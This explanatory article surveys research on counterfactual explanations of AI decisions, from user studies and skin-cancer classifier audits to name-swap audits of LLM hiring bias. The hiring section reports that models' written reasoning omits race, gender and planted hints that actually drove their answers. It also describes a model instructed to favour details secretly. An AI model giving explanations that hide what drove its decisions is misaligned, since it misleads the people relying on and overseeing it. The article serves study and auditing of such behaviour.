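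Kuhl and colleagues offer two explanations, which they did not test: a small change is easier to compare with what one has just done, and a near miss may motivate people to try again. They also point out that players in an invented world can't tell a plausible diet from an implausible one. A loan applicant, however, knows that hardly anyone on €25,000 a year saves €20,000 of it, so the result does not justify giving her implausible advice.

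In the survey afterwards, the groups did not differ in how helpful or usable they found the explanations. The players given the closest counterfactuals did best, but they could not reliably say which plants mattered. They averaged 2.85 correct answers out of five, not significantly better than the 2.5 expected from guessing. The players given plausible counterfactuals averaged 3.21, which was better than guessing but not significantly different from the other group's score. The closest counterfactuals therefore seem to have helped people play well without helping them understand the underlying rule.

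### What people wrongly conclude

Sokol and Flach warned that people generalise from one counterfactual to other cases. A simplified version of the Widmark equation, which ignores the stomach, shows how this goes wrong:

blood alcohol (%) = units / (r × weight) − 0.015 × hours

Weight is in kilograms, and a unit contains 10 grams of alcohol. The factor r is about 0.55 for women and 0.68 for men, and the last term is the alcohol the body breaks down over time. The limit is 0.08%. Everyone in the table has been drinking for 90 minutes.

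| Person | Units | Blood alcohol | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarah, 64 kg | 4 | 0.091% | over |
| Sarah, 64 kg | 3 | 0.063% | under |
| A woman of 50 kg | 3 | 0.087% | over |
| A man of 80 kg | 4 | 0.051% | under |

Sarah's counterfactual is correct, since 3 units instead of 4 would have put her under the limit, but it can mislead people who apply it to themselves. A lighter friend who concludes that 3 units are safe could drive over the limit, and a heavier man who concludes that 4 are too many could leave his car behind unnecessarily. The experiment may have encouraged this mistake, because each test question asked participants to judge a person in light of one named feature, such as weight. Warren and colleagues report how often participants were wrong about each feature, but not whether they had applied one person's threshold to another, so it is unclear how common the mistake is.

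A counterfactual describes only the model, but people also take it as evidence about causes in the world. In two experiments, counterfactual explanations of an AI system's predictions changed participants' beliefs about real-world causes, although the system had only found correlations. This error could not have shown up with SafeLimit, because drinking less really does lower blood alcohol. In a medical or financial app, the same mistake could lead someone to change the wrong thing.

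The feeling of understanding is unreliable. People tend to overestimate how well they understand the mechanisms behind familiar things, which psychologists call the illusion of explanatory depth. Warren and colleagues suggest that explanations of AI decisions may produce something similar. The Alien Zoo results fit this description. Players in the closest group rated their understanding of the feedback at nearly 4 out of 5 on average, but could not reliably name the plants that mattered. However, they were rating the explanations, and a person can understand an explanation's wording without knowing the rule behind it.

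Some researchers evaluate counterfactuals by collecting people's opinions of them. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) analyses CounterEval, a data set in which 206 people rated 30 counterfactual scenarios on eight qualities, including satisfaction, feasibility, trust and understandability. The scenarios came from real counterfactual programs run on income and diabetes data, and the researchers altered some of them to get a wider range of quality. Ratings like these can show which explanations people prefer, but they can't confirm or overturn the results on prediction, because "understandability" here is the rater's own opinion.

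*Towards Unifying Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) tests whether language models can predict the averaged human ratings, so that developers could evaluate explanations without recruiting people. Without training on the ratings, GPT-4 reached 63% accuracy in one test, and Llama 3 reached 59% in another test on a different selection of questions. Newer models would probably do better. But even a perfect predictor would only help developers choose the counterfactuals people like. The SafeLimit and insulin experiments both suggest that these are not necessarily the ones that help people predict a system or catch its mistakes.

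### Can a better format help?

Some of these errors may come from how researchers present counterfactuals. The psychologists who found that counterfactuals change people's causal beliefs also report a way to prevent this, so at least that error seems correctable.

People might over-generalise less if an explanation gives a range, such as a balance of $13,000 to $19,999, instead of a single value, such as $14,000. Explanation cards rely partly on this idea. *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) compared ranges with single values among lay people and varied how they were presented. The presentation affected how quickly participants responded and how ranges, compared with single values, influenced their confidence, but it did not affect their understanding. Participants' comments also showed that they wanted the explanations to be justified,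 which a clearer layout can't do.

Another proposal is to tell people what to do as well as what would have to be different. *Directive Explanations for Actionable Explainability in Machine Learning Applications* (2021) describes an online study comparing how people perceive such instructions and plain counterfactuals. Perceptions matter for getting people to read the advice, but testing whether the advice works would require following applicants until they reapply.

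The length of an explanation might also matter. Warren and colleagues cite a study in which people seemed to prefer explanations that changed three or four features. Computer scientists usually assume that fewer is better, and many methods try to change as few as possible. This finding is again about preferences, and longer explanations could still be harder to use.

There is better evidence for interaction, because the Alien Zoo game measures what people do. *Let's Go to the Alien Zoo* (2022) introduced the game with an experiment comparing closest counterfactuals with no explanation, and Kuhl and colleagues report that the counterfactuals helped. They contrast this with an earlier experiment by Lim and colleagues, also on an abstract task, in which people given what-if explanations did no better than people given none. Lim's participants read a series of explanations and then took a test,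 whereas Alien Zoo players had a goal, acted, saw a counterfactual for what they had just done, and tried again. Kuhl and colleagues think this interaction is why the players learned, and cite education research in which interactive activities produced the deepest understanding.

That is plausible, but the two experiments also differed in subject, explanations and task. SafeLimit participants also guessed before every explanation, and they improved by only about two cases in 40. A direct test would give two groups of loan applicants the same counterfactuals, let only one group try out their own changes, and then ask both groups to predict the lender's decisions on new applicants.

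## Skin-image classifiers and dermatologists

Most participants in the SafeLimit and ChemSafe experiments knew too little to tell a sensible explanation from a strange one. Doctors have that knowledge in their own field. For example, suppose an AI system would have called a mole harmless if the skin around it had been hairier. A dermatologist would find that strange, because hair is not an accepted sign of a harmless mole.

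DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used this kind of knowledge to audit five AI systems that predict from a picture whether a mole is melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer. They altered pictures until each classifier changed its output, and two dermatologists described what was different. The team released the study in May 2023 as *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, and *Nature Biomedical Engineering* published it that December as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*.

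### Why the smallest change is invisible

A loan application has perhaps 20 features, and the applicant knows what each one means. One of the audited classifiers takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, which is 150,528 numbers, three for each pixel, and no single number means anything alone. The search that Wachter and colleagues proposed also works on pictures, but people usually can't see what it has changed.

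Suppose a classifier multiplies each of the 150,528 numbers, which run from 0 to 1, by a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. It adds up the results and a constant to get a score s, and the probability of melanoma is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A picture of a harmless mole scores −3, which is a probability of 5%. Now raise every number with a positive weight by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, and lower every other number by the same amount. The score rises by

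150,528 × 0.01 × 1/255 ≈ 5.9

The new score is 2.9, a probability of 95%, yet nobody could see the difference between the two pictures. Changing a single pixel completely would move the score by at most 0.03. Real classifiers are more complicated but have the same weakness, because thousands of tiny changes can add up.

The altered picture is an adversarial example, which shows that the classifier responds to patterns people cannot see. Classifiers may also use such patterns in ordinary pictures. DeGrave (2024), in his thesis *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*, notes that AI systems can predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, which is hard for doctors, and that researchers can explain only part of how the systems do it. An adversarial example doesn't help a dermatologist investigate such patterns, because the original and altered pictures look the same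 to her.

The usual alternative is a saliency map, which highlights the parts of a picture that contributed most to the output. DeGrave and colleagues tried three kinds and learned only that the classifier was probably using the mole. A highlighted mole could mean that its darkness, texture or number of colours mattered. Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit, says in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that saliency maps are good enough for many purposes but don't suit dermatology, where these attributes overlap.

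### Drawing a different mole

To make changes that people can see, DeGrave and colleagues used a generative model, a program that learns from real pictures how to produce new ones. They improved a method called Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which trains two neural networks together, a generator that alters pictures and a discriminator that learns to tell altered pictures from real ones.

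Let x be a picture, f(x) the classifier's output between 0 and 1, and G(x, c) the altered picture, where c is a target from 0 to 9. Training pushes the generator towards three goals:

- G(x, c) looks real enough to fool the discriminator.
- f(G(x, c)) ≈ c/10 + 0.05, so a target of 9 asks for an output of about 0.95.
- G(G(x, c′), c) ≈ x when c matches the original output, so altering a picture and then altering it back returns roughly the original.

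The last goal is to keep the altered picture recognisable as the same mole. The original method gave this goal a weight of 100. DeGrave and colleagues lowered the weight to 3, judging by eye when the changes had become visible. They chose changes large enough for a dermatologist to notice, so their counterfactuals are not minimal.

They trained a separate generator for each classifier and each of two picture collections, ten in all. Training each one took between a week and a month on one graphics card. The generator made two versions of every picture, one that the classifier labeled benign (harmless) and one that it labeled malignant. The dermatologists compared these two versions with each other, because any flaw the generator adds to all its pictures would appear in both.

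### What the dermatologists found

| Classifier | Origin |
|---|---|
| DeepDerm | A reproduction of a 2017 academic classifier that its developers called "dermatologist-level" |
| ModelDerm 2018 | An academic classifier; a later version has approval for use in Europe |
| Scanoma | A phone app |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | A phone app |
| SIIM-ISIC | A smaller copy of the winner of a 2020 competition, with 3 neural networks instead of 90 |

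DeGrave and colleagues extracted the two apps' models from their installation files. Developers of other well-known systems refused to share theirs, and the ModelDerm team withheld the newer version because it planned to sell it. The audit therefore describes older models, which may not be the ones patients use now.

The first collection, ISIC, contained 20,260 dermoscopic images, taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin. The second, Fitzpatrick17k, contained 889 ordinary photographs. A third set of 282 photographs with biopsy-confirmed diagnoses served only to measure accuracy. It was the only set known not to overlap with any classifier's training data, and none of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on it.

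The dermatologists, Zhuo Ran Cai and Roxana Daneshjou, were co-authors of the study and each had six years of experience. They first rejected pictures with visible flaws. This left 100 dermoscopic pictures and 92 photographs with usable counterfactuals for all five classifiers, or 960 pairs. For each pair, the dermatologists said which version looked more like melanoma and listed the differences, without knowing which version the classifier had called malignant. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so the whole set would have taken each of them about 24 hours.

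| What differed | Effect on the classifiers' outputs | Accepted sign? |
|---|---|---|
| Darker mole | More malignant, except for ModelDerm on dermoscopic pictures | Yes |
| More colours in the mole | Usually more malignant | Yes |
| Irregular pigment network | More malignant for three classifiers on dermoscopic pictures | Yes |
| Blue-white veil over the mole | More malignant, mainly for SIIM-ISIC | Yes |
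| Hair on the surrounding skin | Usually more benign on dermoscopic pictures, sometimes more malignant on photographs | No |
| More prominent skin grooves | More benign for Scanoma and ModelDerm | No |
| Pinker surrounding skin | Depends on the classifier | No |
| Darker surrounding skin | More malignant on photographs | No |

The darkness of the mole was the most common difference for every classifier, so all five relied partly on a feature that dermatologists also use. Relying on this feature can lead to understandable mistakes. Scanoma called one harmless mole malignant because it was dark and had an irregular pigment network, and the dermatologists would have biopsied it for the same reason. Another of Scanoma's false alarms is harder to defend because it depended partly on a lack of prominent grooves in the surrounding skin.

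A counterfactual can show that a classifier responds to hair without showing why. Daneshjou suggests in Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024) that a classifier's training pictures may have included many melanomas on hairy skin. That could explain why a classifier would treat hair as a sign of melanoma, but on dermoscopic pictures the classifiers usually treated hair as a sign that a mole was harmless. Testing her suggestion would require counting how many pictures of melanomas and of harmless moles in each classifier's training data show hair.

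The darker surrounding skin is the most worrying finding, but the counterfactuals can't show whether the generator drew a darker skin tone, poorer lighting or both. DeGrave and colleagues point out that either would be a problem for patients with dark skin, because camera makers often tune colours for light skin. Photographing the same moles in different light would show how much lighting matters on its own.

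### Did the visible change move the classifier?

A generator learns which features occur together in its training pictures, and it may change them together even if the classifier responds to only one of them. To demonstrate this, DeGrave and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures without dots, so it had not learned to use them. They then put a red dot in the corner of every melanoma picture used to train the generator. With the original version of Progressive Exaggeration, the generator changed the dot when it changed the diagnosis. An investigator would have wrongly concluded that the classifier used the dot.

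The fault was in the discriminator, which compared each altered picture with real pictures that had received the target output. Those pictures tended to have dots, so the generator learned to draw dots. DeGrave and colleagues had their discriminator compare altered pictures with all real pictures instead, and the new generator did not change the dot.

They conclude that every difference between the images in a pair matters to the classifier, but one artificial dot is weak evidence for such a general claim. Their generator has to draw realistic pictures, and if pale moles usually appear on hairy skin, it may add hair because that is the easiest way to make a pale mole look realistic. The generator could also hide a faint adversarial pattern among the visible changes, since none of its three goals rules this out.

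The surest way to separate the causes is to change one attribute at a time. Suppose a generator turns a pale mole on hairy skin into a dark mole on hairless skin. Two invented classifiers, which call any picture above 0.5 malignant, give these outputs:

| Picture | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Pale mole, hair | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Dark mole, no hair | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Dark mole, hair | 0.8 | 0.4 |
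| Pale mole, no hair | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The counterfactual compares only the top two rows, where the classifiers agree. The other rows show that hair has no effect on A's output but is the main influence on B's.

DeGrave and colleagues ran such a test for colour by shifting the tint of all 20,260 dermoscopic pictures by computer and running the classifiers again. In line with the dermatologists' findings, a pinker tint made DeepDerm's outputs more benign and Scanoma's more malignant. The largest effect was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output. This is strong evidence that tint, which can vary with the lighting or the camera, affects the classifiers.

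They could not do the same for most of the other attributes, because no existing technique could reliably remove, for example, an irregular pigment network without changing anything else. The findings about hair and skin grooves therefore depend more on trusting the generator. When they retrained a generator, it changed the same attributes, which rules out accidents of training, but a generator that learned a misleading link from its pictures would probably learn it again.

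Some single changes can be made on the skin itself, without a computer. DeGrave describes an earlier study in which researchers applied violet surgical ink to patients' skin and compared a classifier's outputs before and after. The classifier, approved for use in Europe, relied partly on the ink. Photographing a few hairy moles before and after shaving would test the finding about hair in the same way.

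### Newer generators

Researchers have since turned to diffusion models, which learn to make pictures by removing noise step by step. Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) used one in *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*. Their program adds noise to a photograph of a retina, then removes it while a classifier steers the result towards "healthy" or "diseased". A penalty keeps the new picture close to the original.

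An ordinary classifier is a poor guide for changing an image, because a change too small to see can alter its output. Adversarial examples arise for the same reason. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore also trained an adversarially robust classifier, which learns to give nearly the same output despite such changes. It guides the changes towards visible signs of disease but is less accurate. Their program follows the robust classifier's direction but keeps it roughly in line with the ordinary classifier's.

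Experts asked to pick the odd one out could not distinguish the generated retinal photographs from real ones, but they did better than chance with cross-sectional scans of the retina. Ilanchezian and colleagues propose using the generated pictures to train clinicians and educate patients. Realism is a sensible goal for those uses, but it is less reassuring in an audit, because a realistic picture can still contain changes that had no effect on the classifier. Because the robust classifier steered their generation, the pictures also partly reflect that classifier, and a hospital might be using a different one.

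The survey *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* describes another way to check such pictures. Researchers trained a program to add or remove signs of disease in brain scans, and found that the changes correlated strongly with known disease patterns. This supports using the pictures to teach people what a disease looks like. The check would not reveal whether a classifier also relies on something irrelevant, such as the make of the scanner.

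Doctors and auditors may need different counterfactuals. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* recommends that clinical counterfactuals be physiologically plausible and preserve legitimate correlations between features. This suits a doctor who wants to picture a possible patient, but an auditor has to break those correlations to find out which feature the classifier uses, even if the resulting image looks odd.

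### Therapists and wrong advice

The dermatologists had many hours to study a classifier's behaviour, but a clinician with a patient has to decide quickly whether to accept one piece of advice. Lee and Chew (2023), in *Understanding the Effect of Counterfactual Explanations on Trust and Reliance on AI*, tested whether counterfactuals help clinicians make that decision.

Seven therapists, with an average of almost 13 years in stroke rehabilitation, and ten students without such experience watched videos of stroke survivors raising a hand to the mouth as if to drink. They first judged how far each survivor could move and whether the survivor compensated with other parts of the body, such as by leaning. They then saw an AI system's assessment and gave a final answer.

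Each participant used two versions of the system. One showed the three features that mattered most to the AI's assessment, and the other added counterfactuals, for example that the assessment would change from full to limited movement if two measurements of the shoulder and elbow fell to certain values. Participants judged eight cases with each version, and Lee and Chew chose the cases so that the AI was right in three and wrong in five.

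They report that counterfactuals reduced over-reliance on wrong advice by 21%, but their counts show that 21% is the net gain in correct decisions (29 out of 136). The table separates the gains from the losses.

| Change when counterfactuals were added | Therapists | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong advice: fewer acceptances | 11 of 35 | 28 of 50 |
| Right advice: more rejections | 6 of 21 | 4 of 30 |
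| Net gain in right decisions | 5 of 56 | 24 of 80 |

The therapists became 31 percentage points more likely to reject wrong advice, but also 29 points more likely to reject right advice. Counterfactuals seem to have made them more sceptical of the AI in general without helping them spot its mistakes. The students got better at telling wrong advice from right, since their rejections rose by 56 points for wrong advice and only 13 for right advice.

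Whether extra scepticism helps depends on how often the AI is wrong. If w is the share of wrong advice, a is the rise in rejections of wrong advice and b is the rise in rejections of right advice, then

change in the share of right decisions = w × a − (1 − w) × b

In the experiment, 5/8 of the advice was wrong (w = 5/8), so scepticism helped on balance. If only 10% of the advice were wrong and the same rates held, the therapists would catch about 3 more errors in every 100 cases but reject about 26 more correct assessments. These gains and losses would be equal for the therapists if about 48% of the advice were wrong, and for the students if about 19% were. The numbers come from very few people, so they are better evidence that the trade-off exists than of how large it is.

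Lee and Chew also measured how much performance fell after wrong advice, using the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both misses and false alarms. With feature importance alone, the therapists lost 8.6 points out of 100 and the students 18.0. With counterfactuals, they lost 2.8 and 14.0. The therapists' own judgment thus protected them better than the students' did with either explanation. The students' losses differed by only 4 points between explanations, much less than the counts suggest, so part of the gap in the counts may come from differences in their initial judgments.

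Participants gave the version with counterfactuals a trust score of 45 out of 100 and the other version 74. Lee and Chew think the lower score is better calibrated, because the AI was right in only 37.5% of cases. But participants also found the version with counterfactuals more frustrating and less useful, which could lower their trust in a good system just as easily. They also spent 18 seconds longer on each decision with it, and the extra time may have helped them as much as the counterfactuals did.

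A system could try to encourage doubt only when users need it. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) showed arguments against the AI's answer, which are not counterfactuals, only to people who reported high trust. This reduced over-reliance without increasing inappropriate reliance overall. Counterfactuals might work better if they were also shown only to people with high trust, since therapists who already doubt the AI have little use for another reason to reject its advice.

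Lay people don't always become more sceptical either. In *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026), counterfactuals that gave a range of values made participants rely on the AI more, while those that gave a single value had no significant effect.

### When expertise misleads

Unlike the students and the SafeLimit participants, the dermatologists could recognise a bad reason without knowing the right answer. A lay person who sees a pinker picture get a different diagnosis might assume that pink skin is a symptom. The dermatologists knew of no such rule and suspected the lighting. Their suspicion led to a test that a computer could run on 20,260 pictures.

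The same knowledge makes it easy to justify a change that has nothing to do with the disease. Brown spots on the surrounding skin, for instance, influenced the classifiers in different directions. DeGrave and colleagues note that such spots can indicate age or sun exposure, a risk factor for melanoma, although no established guideline uses them for diagnosis. This could be a good reason for a classifier to use the spots, or it could be a doctor's after-the-fact explanation for an accident of the training data. Such explanations should be tested, but the more plausible they are, the easier it is to skip the test.

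Agreement with experts is not a reliable sign of a classifier's quality either. Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which picture in a pair looked more malignant, but other classifiers predicted melanoma more accurately.

Experts may also miss differences they have no terms for. The dermatologists could write down any difference they noticed, but, as DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge, they might have missed a subtle change that strongly affected a classifier. Rejecting flawed pictures beforehand may also have removed some of the strangest changes. In *Using generative AI to investigate medical imagery models and datasets*, Lang and Cole-Lewis (2024) ask experts from several disciplines to review generated pictures. An engineer might recognise the effect of a camera setting that a doctor would mistake for a symptom.

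Professional training may even make counterfactual explanations harder to understand. *If it didn't happen, why would I change my decision?* (2022) reports that judges struggled with counterfactual explanations for the Public Safety Assessment, a risk score that American courts use when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. The paper suggests that legal training may be the reason, because judges often ask whether an injury would have happened without the defendant's actions, but not what would follow if the defendant had a different history. The study was small and did not test this explanation, but the judges reacted consistently.

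To measure how often experts are misled, an audit could include a classifier whose rule the researchers already know. If this classifier responded only to the darkness of the mole, any consistent difference in hair or skin grooves between its benign and malignant pictures would have to come from the generator. The dermatologists would review these pairs along with the others, without knowing which were which. The researchers could then count the irrelevant differences the dermatologists reported to judge how far to trust their findings about the real classifiers.

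## Hiring decisions by language models

Changing one attribute and leaving the rest alone is much easier in text than in pictures, where auditors of skin-image classifiers could seldom do it. Some employers screen job applications with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. They give the model a job description and a CV and ask whether to interview the candidate. An auditor can replace "Todd Baker" with "Tamika Williams", leave the rest of the CV unchanged, and ask again.

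Economists ran this paired-input test on human recruiters first. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes a 2004 experiment in which researchers answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. CVs with White-sounding names got 50% more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names.

A language model can accept a CV and then reject the same CV when asked again. The model computes a probability for every possible next word, and the software usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At zero, the software always takes the most likely word, but *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) points out that the answers can vary even then. A single changed answer is therefore weak evidence that a change to the CV caused it, so the auditor has to repeat the same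 pair of CVs many times or test many pairs.

### From two interview rates to a gap

The most detailed test of this kind is in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025). In one run, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 chose to interview 154 of 240 candidates with names typical of Black Americans (64.2%) and 127 of 240 candidates with the same CVs but names typical of White Americans (52.9%), a gap of 11.25 percentage points.

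How certain this gap is depends on how many pairs got two different answers. Let n be the number of pairs, b the pairs in which only the Black-named candidate got an interview, and c the pairs in which only the White-named candidate did. Then

gap = (b − c)/n

standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n

and a 95% interval reaches about 1.96 standard errors either side of the gap. The two rates fix b − c at 27 but not b and c separately. Suppose b was 35 and c was 8. The standard error is then 2.6 points, and the interval runs from 6.1 to 16.4 points. If the auditor had sent 240 CVs with Black names and a different 240 with White names, the same rates would give an interval from 2.5 to 20.0. Pairing helps because the 197 CVs that got the same answer twice add no noise.

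Even this interval is probably too narrow. Karvonen and Marks used about 120 CVs and gave each both male and female names, so the 240 pairs are not fully independent.

### Adding the employer's details

In earlier tests, a simple warning against discrimination removed racial and gender gaps. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the warning worked only because the prompts contained so little detail. They took real CVs of IT workers and put one of four warnings in every prompt. They then repeated the test with details a real employer might include, such as Meta's name, its office locations and the description of company culture on its careers page.

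The table averages their published results over the four warnings. A positive gap favours Black-named candidates.

| Model | Interviewed, bare test | Interviewed, Meta's details | Gap, bare test | Gap, Meta's details |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 87% | 40% | 1.9 | 11.6 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 86% | 53% | −0.7 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 68% | 1.1 | 8.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 49% | 0.5 | 8.4 |
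| GPT-4o | 75% | 59% | 1.1 | 6.6 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 93% | 83% | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 95% | 80% | 0.5 | 2.1 |

Women also did better than men, usually by a smaller margin. Meta's text includes praise for having "as many different voices as we can get", which might have led the models to favour minorities. Karvonen and Marks deleted every such passage, but gaps of similar size remained. Details from General Motors and Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

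They conclude that the parts of a prompt interact unpredictably. The table suggests a simpler explanation for some of this, which they did not test. A candidate far above the bar gets an interview under any name, so a name can matter only for borderline candidates, and the bare test had few of those. The two models that still interviewed at least 80% of candidates when the prompt included Meta's details had the smallest gaps. The pattern recurred when the models wrote a sentence or two of reasoning before answering. With Meta's details, Gemini interviewed 87% of candidates, with a gap of 0.2 points. When the prompt also asked for only the top 10% of applicants, it interviewed 47% and the gap was 7.2. An auditor could check this explanation by making the bare test stricter without naming any company.

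### Reasons that leave out the name

The written reasoning did not reveal any of this. Where a model had a statistically significant gap, Karvonen and Marks searched its reasoning for race or gender and had GPT-4o review it as well, but found no mention of either.

The study then tested Claude Sonnet 4 in a mode where it writes out long reasoning before answering. It selected Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 CVs changed with the candidate's name and pronouns. Its reasoning about those 63 CVs never cited race or gender either.

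One of them belonged to a military technician with about 20 years of experience and a degree in electrical engineering. The candidate got an interview under the name Tamika Williams because the skills from government work were "transferable", but was turned down under the name Todd Baker, partly for having mostly government and military experience. Someone who read only one of these explanations would find it reasonable. The two names suggest a different race and a different sex, so this pair can't show which of them mattered.

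Researchers had seen such omissions before. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes a 2023 study in which Turpin and colleagues asked models questions with added text that hinted at a particular answer. The models gave that answer more often, but their reasoning did not mention the hint. Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, also used hints without saying so.

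Reasoning models may still be better in this respect. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three of them were substantially more faithful than ordinary models, meaning that their reasoning more often matched what drove the answer. The comparison tested only one kind of hint. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports a similar improvement on standard questions without planted hints, though the reasoning models were still not completely faithful. Karvonen and Marks suggest that the task matters, because a model may need its written steps to solve a hard mathematics problem but can easily produce a plausible reason for either decision about a CV.

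### One candidate or many

A gap of 11 points across a set of CVs doesn't show that Todd Baker in particular lost an interview because of his name. If the software draws words at random, some of the 63 decisions would have changed even with the same name on both copies.

To make a claim about one case, an auditor has to run that case repeatedly. *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, Ness and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which GPT-3.5, an older model, had to choose the better nurse from candidate A, a 54-year-old man, and candidate B, a 26-year-old woman. Over 100 runs, it chose B 74% of the time. When the researchers swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it chose B 30% of the time. If the second version also had 100 runs, that is a drop of 44 points, give or take 12. The model's explanations cited skills or traits in more than 80% of runs and gender in none.

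Matton and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure of faithfulness. They first calculate how far a change moves the model's answers. If p is the original probability of an answer and p′ its probability after the change, the effect is the sum of p′ × ln(p′/p) over all the answers. It is zero when the change makes no difference. For the nurses it is

0.70 × ln(0.70/0.26) + 0.30 × ln(0.30/0.74) ≈ 0.42

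They then count how often the explanations imply that the changed item mattered, which is 0% for gender. They do the same for every other item in the question, such as age, and correlate the two sets of numbers. The correlation is high when explanations mostly cite the items that changed the answer. They find that GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave explanations that hid the influence of safety measures in one set of questions, and made misleading claims about the evidence the models had used in a set of medical questions.

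An average can also hide many individual effects that cancel out. Gao and colleagues ran 24,024 pairs through each of 14 models, and two of their results show this.

| Model | Only the White-named candidate gets a yes | Only the Black-named candidate gets a yes | Pairs with different answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120b | 1,382 | 1,421 | 11.7% | 0.16 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 193 | 354 | 2.3% | 0.67 |

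GPT-oss's gap is statistically indistinguishable from zero and the other model's is not, so an employer who looked only at gaps would prefer GPT-oss. But its answer changed with the name five times as often as the other model's. A candidate rejected by GPT-oss therefore has more reason to complain, even though it favours neither group on average. Race may have nothing to do with most of these changes, since two White names might also get different answers. Testing pairs of names from the same group would show how much of the variation comes from names in general.

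### Warnings and internal edits

Karvonen and Marks tried four warnings, ranging from a short legal reminder to a long statement about fairness, and none was reliably the best. When the prompt included Meta's details, Mistral's gap was 4.1 points with a warning that forbade discrimination in either direction and 14.9 points with one that asked it to check for hidden assumptions. Gemini's gap was larger with the first warning (10.8 points) than with the second (5.4). Every run contained some warning, so these results show that warnings didn't prevent the gaps, but not whether they reduced them.

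Karvonen and Marks also tried changing the models' internals. As a model reads text, it computes long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. They fed each model a separate set of short invented scenarios about people of different races and sexes, and averaged the activations for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction, u. While the model reads a CV, a program moves every activation v along that direction to the midpoint, m, between the two averages:

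v′ = v − (v·u − m)u

Here v·u measures how far v lies along the direction u. If text about White people averages 4 on this scale and text about Black people averages 2, all text gets the midpoint, 3.

With Meta's details, this edit cut Mistral's average gap from 11.6 points to 0.6 in the opposite direction, and Gemma-3 12B's from 10.3 to 0.2. It also worked when the CV contained no name. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a university's alumni network to anonymous CVs, using either historically Black universities, such as Howard, or mostly White ones, such as Georgetown. Mistral favoured the first group by 7.6 points before the edit and the second by 1.0 after it.

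The university was acting as a proxy for race, and it is hard to remove every such clue from a CV. In *Beyond the Name* (2026), models identified candidates' ethnicity from the prose of anonymised CVs at a rate of 0.757.

The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, by between 0.1 and 3.7 points. It also raised the share of candidates that Gemma-3 12B selected for interviews from 53% to 67%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting bias, but the new rate is higher than the earlier rates for both White-named candidates (48%) and Black-named candidates (59%), so the edit evidently changed something besides the gap between them. Making the edit also requires access to a model's internals, which customers of GPT-4o or Claude don't have.

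### Finding influences nobody suspected

Karvonen and Marks found racial and gender gaps because they chose to vary race and gender. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues tried to automate that choice. Their program shows 30 sample applications to a language model, which proposes details that might affect a decision. A second model writes two versions of each application, one with the detail and one without, and a third discards proposals whose versions differ in other ways. The program then gives the remaining pairs to the model being tested, starting with a few hundred applications and adding more in stages.

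The program reports a detail as an unstated influence if it shifts decisions by a statistically significant amount and the model's reasoning cites it as a factor in no more than 30% of the pairs where the decision changed. Testing 100 details at the usual 5% level would produce about five false alarms, so the program divides 5% by the number of details it tests.

Arcuschin and colleagues applied this to seven models across hiring, loans and university admissions. The program rediscovered the preferences for women and for Black-sounding names in hiring, which were 3 to 5 points. It also found influences that earlier work had not looked for. QwQ-32B was 4.0 points more likely to interview candidates whose CVs mentioned Spanish, although the job didn't require it. Gemma-3 27B was 4.4 points more likely to approve a loan when the applicant wrote formally. In one pair of applications, it treated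 borrowing for a holiday as a serious warning sign only in the casually written version.

Claude Sonnet 4's loan approval rate was 6.0 percentage points higher for applicants from ethnic minorities. One applicant was a janitor who reported an income of $156,564. In its reasoning, the model treated this income as strong when he was presented as African American, but as inconsistent with his job and a possible sign of fraud when he was presented as Caucasian.

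Arcuschin and colleagues tested the program on a model they had instructed to favour certain details. The program caught 34 of the 40 cases in which the model was told to do so secretly, and correctly reported none of the 40 in which it was told to state its preference openly.

Of the 52 reported influences, 17 have a 95% interval that includes zero. This is less worrying than it looks, because the formula for the intervals treats the two sets of answers as independent and so loses the precision gained by pairing them. The significance test uses the pairs and is the better guide.

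The program still cannot find an influence that it never proposes, but its proposals go beyond protected attributes such as race and sex. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) also generates CVs automatically, but from a list of protected characteristics, so it would be unlikely to test for a casual writing style. An employer may have good reason to prefer clear writing, and Arcuschin and colleagues leave the user to judge whether such an influence is unfair.

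### What else the edit changed

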